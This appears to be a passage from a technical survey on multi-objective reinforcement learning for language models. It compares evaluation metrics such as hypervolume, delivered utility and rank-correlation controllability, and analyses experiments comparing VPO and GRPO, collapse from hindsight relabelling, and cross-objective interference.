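Takeshita and colleagues alternate between reinforcement learning and rebuilding the training set, adding the circuit that contributed most to each history. They trained on 78 problems with a visible trade-off between area and delay and tested on 45 others. The table shows the hypervolume after ten circuits, as a percentage of the hypervolume of the best circuits from all the methods combined.

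| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 19.1 | 38.4 |
| One circuit at a time, single combined score | 18.0 | 37.8 |
| With circuit history, single combined score | 21.6 | 32.0 |
| With circuit history, added hypervolume | 32.4 | 43.2 |

Even when it could see its earlier circuits, the model trained on a single combined score often submitted the same circuit again, because a copy earned as much as the original. Penalizing repetition removed most of the copies, but the model still did worse than the one trained on added hypervolume, so that model's advantage came from more than avoiding duplicates.

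The size of the gain over the original models is uncertain, with 95% intervals of 2.1 to 24.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.6 to 9.0 for the larger one. It also depends on how many circuits are generated. Across thirty pooled trials of ten circuits each, the original 7-billion-parameter model covered about as much of the frontier as the trained one. The main benefit of training that model was reaching this coverage with fewer circuits.

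## Measuring coverage and detecting collapse

The usual metrics for multi-objective systems score the set of solutions a system produces. Most of them don't depend on which weighting led to which solution, so a policy that ignores its weighting can still score well. An evaluator therefore needs one measure of how good the set is and another of how well the policy follows the requested weighting. If the system produces pools of candidates, the evaluator also has to check that the candidates are good as well as varied.

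With language models, each prompt has its own frontier, so the evaluator should compute each metric for each prompt separately and then average over prompts. Pooling reward vectors from different prompts would make a model that gives only one answer per prompt look varied, because some prompts are harder than others.

### Scores for a set of solutions

The formula for hypervolume, with a set S and a poor reference point b, is

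HV(S) = volume of all points z with b ≤ z ≤ r for at least one r in S

Sparsity sorts the solutions on each component separately and averages the squared gaps between neighbouring values. Lower values usually count as better, because the solutions are closer together:

SP(S) = [1 / (|S| − 1)] × sum over components j and neighbours i of (rⱼ(i+1) − rⱼ(i))²

Expected utility is the average, over weightings, of the best score in the set:

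EU(S) = average over w of [ max over r in S of w · r ]

For reward-space diversity, the distance between two reward vectors is the sum of the absolute differences on each component. The average over all pairs in a pool of n is

RD = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × sum over pairs i < j of Σ_c |r_c(yᵢ) − r_c(yⱼ)|

The table applies these formulas to sets of answers from the running example, plus a pair of poor answers. The reference point is (−0.1, −0.1) and the weightings are uniform. The last column gives the most that any weighted-sum user would lose by having that set instead of all four original answers.

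| Set | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Expected utility | Diversity | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.64 | near 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.21 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| C and D | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A, B and D | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Unlike most other metrics, hypervolume is always higher for a set that dominates another. But when neither set dominates, the ranking can depend on the reference point. In the table, D alone has three times the hypervolume of A and B together, but with the reference point at (−1, −1), A and B score higher, at 3.00 against 2.89. Evaluators often rescale the returns first, using the lowest and highest values across all the systems compared, so adding another system can change every system's score.

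Hayes and colleagues object that a gain in hypervolume does not correspond to any gain a user would notice. They also consider the metric unsuitable when users' preferences are known to be weighted sums, because it can rise when a solution is added that no such user would choose. For example, adding C to A, B and D raises hypervolume from 0.70 to 0.73 but leaves expected utility at 0.79.

Sparsity is the easiest of the four measures to misread. The two poor answers have a lower sparsity than A, B and D because they are closer together. The formula needs at least two solutions, but a collapsed policy's measured returns usually differ slightly by chance, so its sparsity is near zero. Adikari and colleagues warn that a frontier that has collapsed to one solution therefore appears to score well, and they report sparsity only alongside hypervolume.

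Expected utility and the largest loss both measure how well a set serves users. *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues, 2015) proposed metrics of both kinds because the measures then in use did not directly express utility for the user. A set can score well on expected utility but badly on the largest loss if it serves most users well and a few very badly.

### Available and delivered utility

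The expected utility formula above has the same form as VPO's set-level reward, so using it to compare VPO with other methods tests VPO on its own training objective. A high score on held-out prompts still shows that the training generalised, but it is weak evidence that the set would be useful for anything else. Best@k under a fixed target weighting and a non-linear utility, such as the lower of the two scores, are more independent tests. In one MuSiQue comparison by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, VPO's lead over GRPO with three candidates was 0.026 averaged over weightings and 0.038 under the target weighting, so the lead did not depend on using VPO's own objective.

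For a weight-conditioned policy the formula has a second problem, because it assumes that every user gets the best solution in the set. Suppose a policy has learned A, B and D but has A and B the wrong way round, so that it writes B when the first component matters most and A when the second does. The set still contains a best answer for every weighting, and its expected utility is 0.79. The users actually get

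delivered utility = average over w of w · r(π_w) = 0.37

where r(π_w) is the reward vector of the answer that the policy writes when it receives w. A policy that always writes D would deliver 0.70.

Papers use the name "expected utility" for both quantities. *Performance indicators*, a page in the documentation for the MORL-Baselines code library, describes a function that takes only a frontier and a list of weights, so it doesn't track which weighting produced which solution. When *C-MORL* (2024) evaluates a single conditioned policy, it uses the results of running the policy at each weighting. The available version is appropriate if the user can try every solution and pick one. For a conditioned policy, the evaluator should also report the delivered version, because the gap between the two is the loss from giving users the wrong solution.

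### Testing whether the policy follows the weighting

de las Heras Molins and colleagues use the term controllability for the degree to which changing the weighting changes behaviour in the intended way. They measure it separately for each component with Spearman's rank correlation. The evaluator runs the policy at many weightings, ranks the runs by the weight on component c, ranks them again by the return on that component, and computes

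ρ_c = covariance of the two rankings / product of their standard deviations

A rank correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always goes with a higher return, and −1 means that it always goes with a lower one. In five runs of the four-answer example, with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the first component, a perfect policy writes B, B, D, A and A, which score 0, 0, 0.7, 1 and 1 on that component. Its correlation is 0.95, slightly below 1 because of the ties. The policy that confuses A and B gets −0.95. For a policy that always writes D, the correlation is undefined because its returns never change.

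The test used the three games and three kinds of agent described earlier, with 30 evenly spaced weightings. Only the agent that receives the weighting can respond to a request, but the standard metrics did not reliably distinguish it from the other two. The cosine similarity in the table measures how closely the direction of the return vector matches that of the weighting.

| Game | Metric | Fixed reward | Random weightings, hidden | Random weightings, shown |
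| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team battle game | Expected utility | 2.307 | 1.648 | 1.690 |
| Team battle game | Cosine similarity | 0.788 | 0.764 | 0.848 |
| Snake | Expected utility | 1.990 | 1.762 | 1.971 |
| Snake | Cosine similarity | 0.783 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| Tetris | Expected utility | 5.680 | 5.706 | 5.817 |
| Tetris | Cosine similarity | 0.651 | 0.646 | 0.716 |

The fixed-reward agent had the highest expected utility and hypervolume in the same two of the three games. Sparsity did separate the agents, but the controllable one scored worst in every game (at least 0.007, against at most 0.0006 for the others).

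The rank correlations for the conditioned agent are much more informative:

| Game | First component | Second component | Third component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team battle game | Avoiding death: 0.520 | Experience: 0.737 | Destroying towers: 0.056 |
| Snake | Food: −0.160 | Eating other snakes' remains: −0.655 | Avoiding collisions: 0.959 |
| Tetris | Clearing several lines: 0.874 | Dropping pieces fast: 0.733 | Rotating pieces: 0.695 |

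In Tetris, a user can control all three components. In Snake, raising the weight on eating remains made the agent eat fewer of them, and the correlations for food and for towers were not statistically significant. de las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the reward design, the training or the game itself may be responsible. Mismatched reward scales are one plausible cause, because the reward for eating remains is 0.01 while the penalty for a collision is 1.

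With three or more components, even a perfect policy can show an imperfect correlation between a component's weight and its return. Suppose two solutions are worth (0.9, 0.9, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The first is better under the weights (0.30, 0.70, 0) and the second under (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), so a perfect policy switches to the second, and its return on the first component drops from 0.9 to 0 even though that component's weight has risen slightly. The evaluator can avoid this with a sweep, which raises one weight in steps and keeps the others in fixed proportion to one another. The policy then trades off only two quantities, the chosen component and a fixed mixture of the rest, and a perfect policy's return on the chosen component never falls as its weight rises. If the measured return does fall, the cause is noise or a fault in the policy.

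Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, ran such sweeps on simulated humanoid robots with five style components, such as arm swing and energy use. They measured responsiveness (the average slope of a component's return as its own weight rises), leakage (the average size of the slopes on the other components) and selectivity (responsiveness divided by leakage). Because their steps are evenly spaced, the average slope depends only on the two ends of the sweep and misses any jump or dip in between. Plotting the whole curve, as they also do, is therefore useful.

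In one simulator, combining the rewards before estimating advantages gave the highest hypervolume (0.316, against 0.109 for combining the advantages) but the lowest selectivity (1.61 against 2.16). In the other simulator, combining the advantages was better on both, with a hypervolume of 0.298 against 0.238 and a selectivity of 1.39 against 1.27. Hypervolume therefore did not predict how precisely a user could steer the robot. Selectivity also needs careful interpretation, because some leakage is unavoidable when reward components conflict, since improving one along the frontier worsens another.

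Huang and colleagues also argue that their policies must respond to the weighting, because a policy that ignored it and scored about 0.5 on every component would have a hypervolume of only 0.5⁵, or 0.03. This check is too lenient, because a policy that ignored the weighting but scored 0.8 on every component would reach 0.33, more than any of their policies.

A better baseline is the policy's own score with the weightings shuffled, so that the policy receives one weighting and the evaluator scores its answer under another. In the four-answer example, shuffling cuts a perfect policy's delivered utility from 0.79 to 0.58, while a policy that always writes D gets 0.70 either way. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found a similar lack of change on the maze, in a version of GRPO with the weighting in the prompt. It scored 0.205 under the target weighting whether the prompt contained the target or a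 random weighting, which suggests that it was ignoring the weighting it received. It also scored 0.205 with either three or six candidates, so the candidates were practically identical.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the returns, so a policy whose return rises only from 0.01 to 0.02 as the weight increases still gets a perfect score. Quality therefore needs its own metric. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated city with 100 kinds of resource and 100 kinds of demand. On one problem there, replacing a plain network with a graph network raised hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million, but the ordering score, an average rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.54. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means no association, so the graph network's policy barely followed its weighting. The benchmark also reports the share of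 a policy's solutions that no other solution from the same policy dominates. A dominated solution is a mistake because the user would have done at least as well with a different weighting. On three problems with five components, a method with high hypervolume had shares of only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.22.

### Collapse from relabelled experience

A policy can also lose coverage because of how the algorithm reuses its data. Methods that learn from stored experience record each step with the weighting the agent was given. Hindsight relabelling, a technique from tasks with a single goal, relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the agent reached. The multi-objective version replaces the requested weighting with the trade-off the agent achieved, calculated by rescaling the rewards to sum to 1.

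*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested the effect of hindsight relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. Relabelling reduced delivered utility in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, by up to four standard deviations. It helped in one and made no clear difference in 16.

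The standard relabelling procedure sets negative rewards to zero before rescaling. An energy cost is always negative, so the relabelled weighting could never put weight on saving energy. Correcting this fault removed the harm on one task, a four-legged robot with two reward components. The 19 harmful cases are those that remained after the correction.

Bonin and colleagues explain the remaining harm with the example of a one-legged hopping robot that falls over after a few dozen steps. The robot moves in roughly the same way before falling, whatever balance of speed and energy the user requested, and relabelling records the trade-off it achieved as the one requested. After many such episodes, the critic has trained on a narrow cluster of weightings and has little basis for judging actions under any other. In three of the four severely harmed cases they examined, performance held up for weightings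 near the achieved trade-off and dropped steeply for those further away.

Several further tests support this account over the alternative that the achieved trade-offs are just noisy labels. The critic's prediction errors were smaller on relabelled data in 34 of the 36 combinations, and using a less noisy estimate of the achieved trade-off recovered only 7% of the loss. On the hopping robot, relabelling half of the steps did no harm, relabelling three quarters did some, and relabelling all of them caused the collapse, so a minority of steps with their original weightings was enough to prevent it. Early falls made the damage worse but were not necessary for it, since a swimming robot whose episodes never end early was also among the worst affected. Relabelling with uniformly drawn weightings, unrelated to the outcome, had no clear effect on the two tasks tested.

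They measure the collapse in two ways. Effective coverage estimates how many distinct trade-offs a set offers:

C = exp(−Σₖ sₖ ln sₖ)

where sₖ is the share of weightings under which solution k is best. Abandoned preference mass is the share of weightings that a policy serves clearly worse than a baseline does:

abandoned preference mass = share of weightings w with U(w) < 0.9 U₀(w)

where U(w) is the best score on the policy's frontier and U₀(w) the best score on the baseline's. With A, B and D as the baseline:

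| Set | Effective coverage | Abandoned preference mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and D | 2.97 | 0% |
| D | 1.00 | 44% |
| A and B | 2.00 | 26% |
| (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) | 2.00 | 100% |

Effective coverage does not distinguish the good pair from the poor one, because it depends only on how the solutions divide up the weightings. In the experiments, the damage from relabelling had a rank correlation of −0.73 with abandoned preference mass and only 0.40 with effective coverage. The first correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, as Bonin and colleagues acknowledge, because both quantities come from the same frontiers. Abandoned preference mass is more useful for showing which users lost out. It requires a trained baseline for comparison and positive utilities. With a baseline utility of −10, for example, the threshold would be −9, which the baseline itself would not meet.

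The repair keeps most of the original request:

weighting used = 0.75 × requested weighting + 0.25 × achieved weighting

Suppose the robot always achieves a weight of 0.96 on speed, while users request anything from 0 to 1. Full relabelling trains the critic only at 0.96, while mixing trains it on weights from 0.24 to 0.99. With the same mixing coefficient for every combination, mixing met the researchers' criterion for recovery in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and reduced their average abandoned preference mass from 69% to 6%. It also increased the benefit in the one combination that relabelling had helped, but made one of the 16 neutral combinations worse.

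The tests covered only tasks with two or three reward components and methods that learn from stored experience. GRPO and PPO would not have this failure, but any training scheme that narrows the range of weightings the policy is trained on could have a similar effect.

### Variety without competence

Reward-space diversity doesn't measure quality, so failed answers can inflate it. An unreadable answer, for example, gets a vector of zeros, which is far from the vector of any good answer. A pool with fifteen copies of D and fifteen unreadable answers would have a diversity of 0.72, although it contains only one distinct usable solution.

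Counting the candidates that are both distinct and good avoids this. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues count the distinct reward vectors in their pools of thirty MuSiQue candidates and how many of these are competent, meaning they score at least half of the maximum under the target weighting.

| Measure | Untrained model | GRPO | VPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct candidates per pool | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
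| Competent distinct candidates per pool | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |
| Groups of three with more than one distinct candidate | 45.4% | 10.8% | 85.3% |

The untrained model has the most distinct candidates, but only about a fifth of them are competent, and its best@30 is the lowest of the three. Most of GRPO's distinct candidates are competent, but it rarely produces more than one. VPO keeps most of the untrained model's variety and has more than twice as many competent candidates as either of the other two. The model trained on the sum of fixed-weight scores also has high diversity (0.814, compared with VPO's 0.587), but its best@30 is the lowest of all the trained models.

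The choice of competence threshold affects what the count means. On a MuSiQue question with four supporting paragraphs, a candidate that cites all four but answers incorrectly gets 4/7 of the maximum and counts as competent, while one that answers correctly but cites none of them gets 3/7 and does not count. An evaluator who cares mainly about the final answer should set a separate threshold for it.

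### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best@k stays flat as k grows | The model writes one solution per prompt | Count distinct reward vectors per prompt, and compare with the untrained model at the same sampling settings |
| Diversity is high but best@k is low | Many candidates are weak or unreadable | Count competent distinct candidates, and recompute diversity without the unreadable ones |
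| Scores hardly change with the requested weighting | The policy ignores its input, or one solution really is best throughout | Shuffle the weightings, then train a specialist at one corner to see whether a better solution exists |
| Available utility is well above delivered utility | The policy has learned good solutions but gives them to the wrong users | Compute the rank correlation for each component |
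| One component's return falls as its weight rises | Badly scaled rewards, or too little practice at extreme weightings | Sweep that weight alone, then rescale the component and retrain |
| Performance is good near one weighting and poor elsewhere | Training covered a narrow range of weightings | Plot the weightings in the training data, and compute abandoned preference mass against a baseline |
| The policy never responds to a cost component | Relabelling sets negative rewards to zero | Check whether any relabelled weighting puts weight on the cost |
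| Hypervolume and expected utility rank two systems differently | The reference point, or solutions that no weighted sum favours | Repeat with several reference points, and decide which preferences users really have |

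## When training produces distinct specialised solutions

A policy that writes one answer without seeing the weighting should learn a compromise. Rewarding the best of several answers should instead favour specialised ones. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested both predictions on four tasks, and the results broadly agree with them. It is less clear how much the random weightings add once the reward is already based on the best of several answers.

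### Four tasks, five ways of training

In the maze task, the model writes a list of moves through a 9-by-9 grid. Gold lies around one corner and diamonds around another, and the step limit lets a route reach either corner but not both. The four reward components are reaching the exit, the share of gold collected, the share of diamonds collected and the share of lava tiles avoided. A route that misses the exit gets zero on all four. A route that reaches the exit with all the gold and no diamonds, while avoiding all the lava, averages 0.75, as does one that collects all the diamonds and no gold under the same conditions.

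In MuSiQue, four components check the citations and the fifth measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. EUREQA has one pass/fail component for each of the five hidden entities in a chain. ToolRL scores the format, the function names, the parameter names and the parameter values separately.

The table shows best@30 under the target weighting, with reward-space diversity in brackets.

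| Training | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.714 (0.905) | 0.423 (0.634) | 0.153 (0.171) | 0.123 (0.026) |
| One answer, fixed weights (GRPO) | 0.432 (0.003) | 0.728 (0.054) | 0.236 (0.119) | 0.925 (0.044) |
| One answer, hidden random weights | 0.432 (0.090) | 0.728 (0.061) | 0.237 (0.105) | 0.907 (0.064) |
| One answer, fixed weights, reward for the best of four samples | 0.577 (0.671) | 0.802 (0.175) | 0.237 (0.140) | 0.954 (0.131) |
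| Three answers, fixed weights, scores added up | 0.436 (0.187) | 0.633 (0.814) | 0.267 (0.526) | 0.905 (0.308) |
| Three answers, random weights, best answer counts (VPO) | 0.593 (1.006) | 0.832 (0.587) | 0.279 (0.512) | 0.952 (1.297) |

Hidden random weights never improved on GRPO by more than 0.001, as the averaging argument predicts. Asking for three answers under fixed weights helped on EUREQA, made almost no difference on the maze and hurt performance on the other two tasks. VPO, which combines the two changes, beat GRPO on all four tasks.

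VPO also differs from the row above it by counting the best answer instead of adding up the scores. No run kept the weights fixed and counted the best answer within a response. The nearest comparison is the model rewarded for the best of four independent samples, which achieved most of VPO's gain over GRPO on the maze (0.145 of 0.161) and MuSiQue (0.074 of 0.104), all of it on ToolRL, and none on EUREQA. VPO leads the best fixed-weight method by 0.016 on the maze, 0.030 on MuSiQue and 0.012 on EUREQA, and trails it by 0.002 on ToolRL. So for a fixed target, a large part of the benefit seems to come from rewarding the best of several attempts, with or without random weights. The random weights may matter more for variety, since VPO's diversity is well above that of the best-of-four model on every task.

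These small leads could also be chance, because the main comparison has one training run per method and task. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained VPO on MuSiQue again for other experiments, which gives some idea of how much runs vary. Three VPO runs reached a best@30 of 0.832, 0.847 and 0.860, and two GRPO runs reached 0.728 and 0.767. VPO's lead over GRPO is clearly larger than the variation between runs, but its lead over the best-of-four model is not. The test sets are also small for ToolRL (80 prompts) and the maze (100), and 156 of the 682 EUREQA test questions have the same chain of entities as a training question.

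### Rival explanations

VPO scores three answers per response, so its advantage might come only from more feedback. To check this on MuSiQue, the researchers gave GRPO 24 responses per prompt instead of eight, which matched VPO's number of scores but used roughly three times the compute. GRPO's best@3 rose from 0.741 to 0.763, compared with 0.779 for VPO. Adding hidden random weights to the larger GRPO run gave 0.755. More feedback accounts for over half of the gap at three candidates, and the remaining 0.016 is too small to be conclusive because separate VPO runs ranged from 0.742 to 0.779 on this measure. A comparison at thirty candidates, where VPO's lead is usually larger, would have been more informative.

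As described earlier, GDPO's separate normalisation of each component made almost no difference on MuSiQue, so badly balanced components do not explain the gap. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found similarly little difference on code, using seven rewards for properties such as valid syntax, correct output and speed. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, though GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion.

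Third, GRPO's model might do as well as VPO's if it sampled more randomly. On MuSiQue, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 improved both methods by about 0.02 at thirty candidates, leaving VPO's lead near 0.08. On EUREQA, its lead shrank from 0.034 to 0.014, which is less than one standard deviation of VPO's score. Sampling temperature is therefore a plausible explanation for VPO's lead on EUREQA, but a poor one on MuSiQue.

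### Competitive programming and evolutionary search

The largest experiment used LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the coding problems described earlier, once with GRPO and once with VPO, then tested both versions on 279 later problems. The GRPO version solved more problems with one attempt, but the VPO version overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The VPO version's best program passed a larger share of tests at every pool size.

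They then ranked the 279 problems by how often either model had solved them in a separate round of thirty candidates each, and ran an evolutionary search with each model on the bottom fifty, which neither had solved. In each of 200 iterations, the model wrote three new programs and received the test results. Both searches finished on 32 of the fifty problems. On those, VPO kept finding new solutions throughout the search, while GRPO stopped improving early. The paper plots these results but doesn't list how many problems each model solved.

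This result is the closest to how people would use such a model, but it is hard to interpret. In a separate round of sampling without search, the best of thirty VPO candidates scored 0.44 on these 32 problems, against 0.26 for GRPO. VPO's search may therefore have started from better programs, and the experiment does not show whether it also made better use of the feedback. The comparison also leaves out the other training methods. This matters because random weights drawn uniformly over dozens of tests rarely favour a narrow specialist, so most of VPO's advantage may come from the three-answer format or the best-answer reward.

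With a single answer, VPO scored below GRPO on the maze and below the best-of-four model on ToolRL, adding to its weak single-answer results on MuSiQue and UltraFeedback. Some loss is inherent in the objective. In the four-answer example with equal weights, an answer picked at random from the ideal set of A, B and D scores 0.57 on average, while a policy that always writes D scores 0.70.

### Components that disagree

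If one answer is best under every weighting, a second answer adds nothing to a set. To check for this, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues calculated the average correlation between pairs of reward components over all the answers that each trained model wrote for the test prompts.

| Task | Correlation, VPO | Correlation, GRPO | VPO's lead at best@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 0.39 | 0.37 | +0.161 |
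| MuSiQue | 0.13 | 0.15 | +0.096 |
| EUREQA | 0.03 | 0.03 | +0.036 |
| ToolRL | 0.86 | 0.62 | +0.027 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.95 | 0.82 | −0.004 |

VPO had its three largest leads on tasks where the correlation was low, and it had no lead on UltraFeedback. But among those three tasks, the lead was larger where the correlation was higher, and VPO also had a gain on ToolRL despite a high correlation. With only five tasks, the researchers call the pattern an observation, not a tested relationship.

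ToolRL may be less of an exception than it looks, because the model rewarded for the best of four samples did just as well there with fixed weights as with random ones. Its gain over GRPO may therefore not come from trade-offs between reward components, since keeping the best of several attempts can help even when there is only one score.

The correlation is also a rough measure, because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose the answers to an easy prompt score (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and those to a hard prompt score (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). The two components have a correlation of −1 within each prompt, but +0.88 across all four answers, because one prompt is harder. Failed answers can also raise the correlation. Adding four unreadable answers worth (0, 0) to answers A, B, C and D raises it from −0.91 to +0.09. VPO's ToolRL pools combine a high correlation with very high diversity,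 which is what a mixture of complete successes and complete failures would produce.

Another problem is that the researchers measured the correlations after training, and on ToolRL the two methods gave quite different values for the same task. To predict whether VPO will help, a designer needs the correlation before training, preferably measured within each prompt.

Older work on optimisation supports the general idea. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, generated artificial problems with a chosen correlation between the objectives, each small enough to check all 262,144 solutions. With five objectives and a correlation of −0.2, about a tenth of all solutions were Pareto-optimal. At a correlation of 0.9, the share was around one in ten thousand, or a few dozen solutions. Nearly all of those were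 supported, so weighted sums would miss few of them.

Designers often unintentionally choose reward components that agree on which solutions are better. Four of the code rewards that Hu and colleagues use form a chain in which a program must parse before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass the tests. Of any two programs, one always scores at least as well as the other on all four rewards, so there are no trade-offs for a varied set of programs to cover, however many checks the chain contains. Separate unit tests can create trade-offs, because two programs can each pass tests that the other fails.

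Gating has a similar effect. In the tool-calling experiments in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026), the rewards for format, length and structure drop to zero whenever the call is inaccurate. With two, three and four such rewards, the overlap between them accounted for 34%, 49% and 57% of the variance in the combined training signal.

Near-duplicate reward components also skew random weightings toward whatever they measure. Suppose four of five components measure correctness in slightly different ways and the fifth measures brevity. Uniform draws give correctness 80% of the weight on average. A brief but incorrect answer beats a correct but long one when brevity gets more than half the weight, which happens in 6% of draws. Merging the four duplicates into one component raises that share of draws to 50%.

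Merging is safer than trying to remove the correlation mathematically. Olaleye and colleagues tested such a method, called whitening, and found that it can give a reward a negative weight. With two rewards weighted a and b, this happens to the lighter one when their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

In a mathematics run with weights of 1 and 0.3, the correlation was about 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.55, and training lowered the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13. Random weightings would often cause the same problem. At a correlation of 0.9, 77% of uniform draws over two components would reverse the one with the smaller weight.

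Disagreement between reward components may also help keep training going, because GRPO stops learning once every response in a group gets the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from post-training, reports that a model trained on answer overlap alone collapsed, while one trained on several components did not. It attributes this to the components not all reaching their maximum together, and warns that five rewards that all track correctness would not protect against collapse.

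### A reward that compares answers

Disagreement between the reward components does not produce distinct solutions unless the training reward takes it into account. On the maze, the components disagree enough for VPO to produce varied routes, but GRPO with hidden random weights ended with a diversity of 0.090. A model trained to give three answers, with the scores added up, did little better. During training, that model's diversity stagnated or stayed below VPO's on the maze, MuSiQue and ToolRL. On EUREQA the two were close, and adding up the scores also worked best there compared with the single-answer methods. GX-Chen and colleagues found that a set reward was also needed with independent samples.

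A policy might also specialise if it is shown the weighting. In the one maze run where Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this, the model ignored the weighting. Its score of 0.205 at three candidates was worse than GRPO's (0.432) and even the untrained model's (0.341), so besides failing to specialise, it failed to learn the task properly under any weighting.

The maze run shows that a policy can collapse even when it receives the weighting, but it is weak evidence against conditioning in general. Each of the 1,000 mazes kept a single weighting for all three passes through the data, so the model was never trained on the same maze with two different weightings. Training also lasted only about two dozen steps. As described earlier, Gupta and colleagues got a language model to follow weights in its prompt, and several groups have done the same with policies for control tasks. On UltraFeedback,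 the conditioned model learned normally but scored slightly below GRPO (0.767 against 0.779 with fifty candidates).

### Room for enough answers

In theory, a response needs one slot for every supported answer to guarantee the best answer for any target. The experiments barely test this condition, because every VPO run used three answers per response. Three suits the maze, where the obvious specialists are a gold route, a diamond route and a route that avoids lava. Nobody has tested whether five or ten slots would do better on tasks with more components.

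Some evidence suggests that VPO's three answers complement one another. The published best@3 scores draw three candidates at random from the thirty in ten responses. All three come from the same response in only 0.25% of draws, so these scores hardly ever measure a response as the model wrote it. When the researchers kept responses whole, VPO scored highest on the maze at two or more candidates, whereas with random draws the best-of-four model was still ahead at three. The whole-response scores are the relevant ones for an application that requests one response and uses everything in it.

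### A base model that can produce the alternatives

Training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes writes, but those answers can be rare at first. On ToolRL, the untrained model had a best@30 of only 0.123 and almost no diversity, and training with VPO raised best@30 to 0.952. After training with VPO, the model could also list three routes through the maze, which it could hardly do before.

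Training can learn from rare answers because it samples so many. If a useful route has a probability of 0.1% per attempt, a group of eight responses with three routes each contains it 2.4% of the time, or about seventy times over the 3,000 maze prompts in a training run. Whether that is enough to learn from depends on how similar the mazes are. An answer a hundred times rarer would probably never appear.

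The maze also shows what training can take away:

| Candidates | Untrained model | Best of four, fixed weights | VPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.341 | 0.526 | 0.512 |
| 5 | 0.457 | 0.552 | 0.564 |
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.591 |
| 30 | 0.714 | 0.577 | 0.593 |

VPO scores far above the untrained model with three candidates, about the same with ten and well below it with thirty. Its score barely changes after ten, while the untrained model's is still rising and is not far from the 0.75 that a perfect single-corner route scores. The untrained model could therefore already produce good routes, and every trained model stopped producing some of them. VPO's training does not reward variation from one response to the next, so extra responses may just repeat the same routes. Someone who could make thirty attempts, and had a reliable scorer that takes little compute, would have done better on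 this task with the untrained model.

This reversal did not happen on the other three main tasks, where the untrained model was far behind at every pool size.

### When one component falls

Training on a combined score can sacrifice one component outright instead of reaching a balanced compromise. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They count a component as affected if its score falls from its peak by more than both the noise level and 15% of its range while another component improves.

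The main experiment rewarded mathematics answers for accuracy, clear step-by-step structure and brevity. It compared nine established ways of combining the rewards and one new one on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the component that fell each time. The nine established methods include Tchebycheff scalarisation and several that adjust the weights during training, so replacing the weighted sum did not reliably prevent interference.

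The base model affected interference more than the training method did. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and only the plain weighted sum caused interference on Qwen3-1.7B. The same split appeared in larger models, where identical training lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and raised it from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. Results about specialisation on one base model may therefore not carry over to another, and the VPO experiments used only one model per task.

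Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone to check whether the other rewards were limiting its accuracy. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 with all three rewards. The brevity reward probably accounts for much of the difference. A response earns it by being shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the threshold falls as the model writes less. By the end of training, responses were about 113 tokens long with all three rewards and 505 with accuracy alone.

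Lu and Jiang derive a rule for which components an update will improve. For a small step of size η,

change in component m ≈ η × average over prompts of Cov(r_m, s)

where s is the combined score and the covariance is over the model's responses to the same prompt. A component improves if the responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on that component. Suppose a policy writes A half the time and D half the time, with equal weights. D has the higher combined score, but A is better on the first component, so the covariance is −0.015 and the next update lowers the first component. If the policy writes all four answers equally often, the covariance is +0.006 and the same weights raise it. The sign therefore has to be checked throughout training.

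The rule warns of some failures but misses others. On an instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness declined. But accuracy in the mathematics runs fell from 0.50 to 0.36 with almost no negative covariances. In a summarisation task, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, although the rule had flagged only 2% of prompts. The rule describes a single small step, while these declines built up over many steps.

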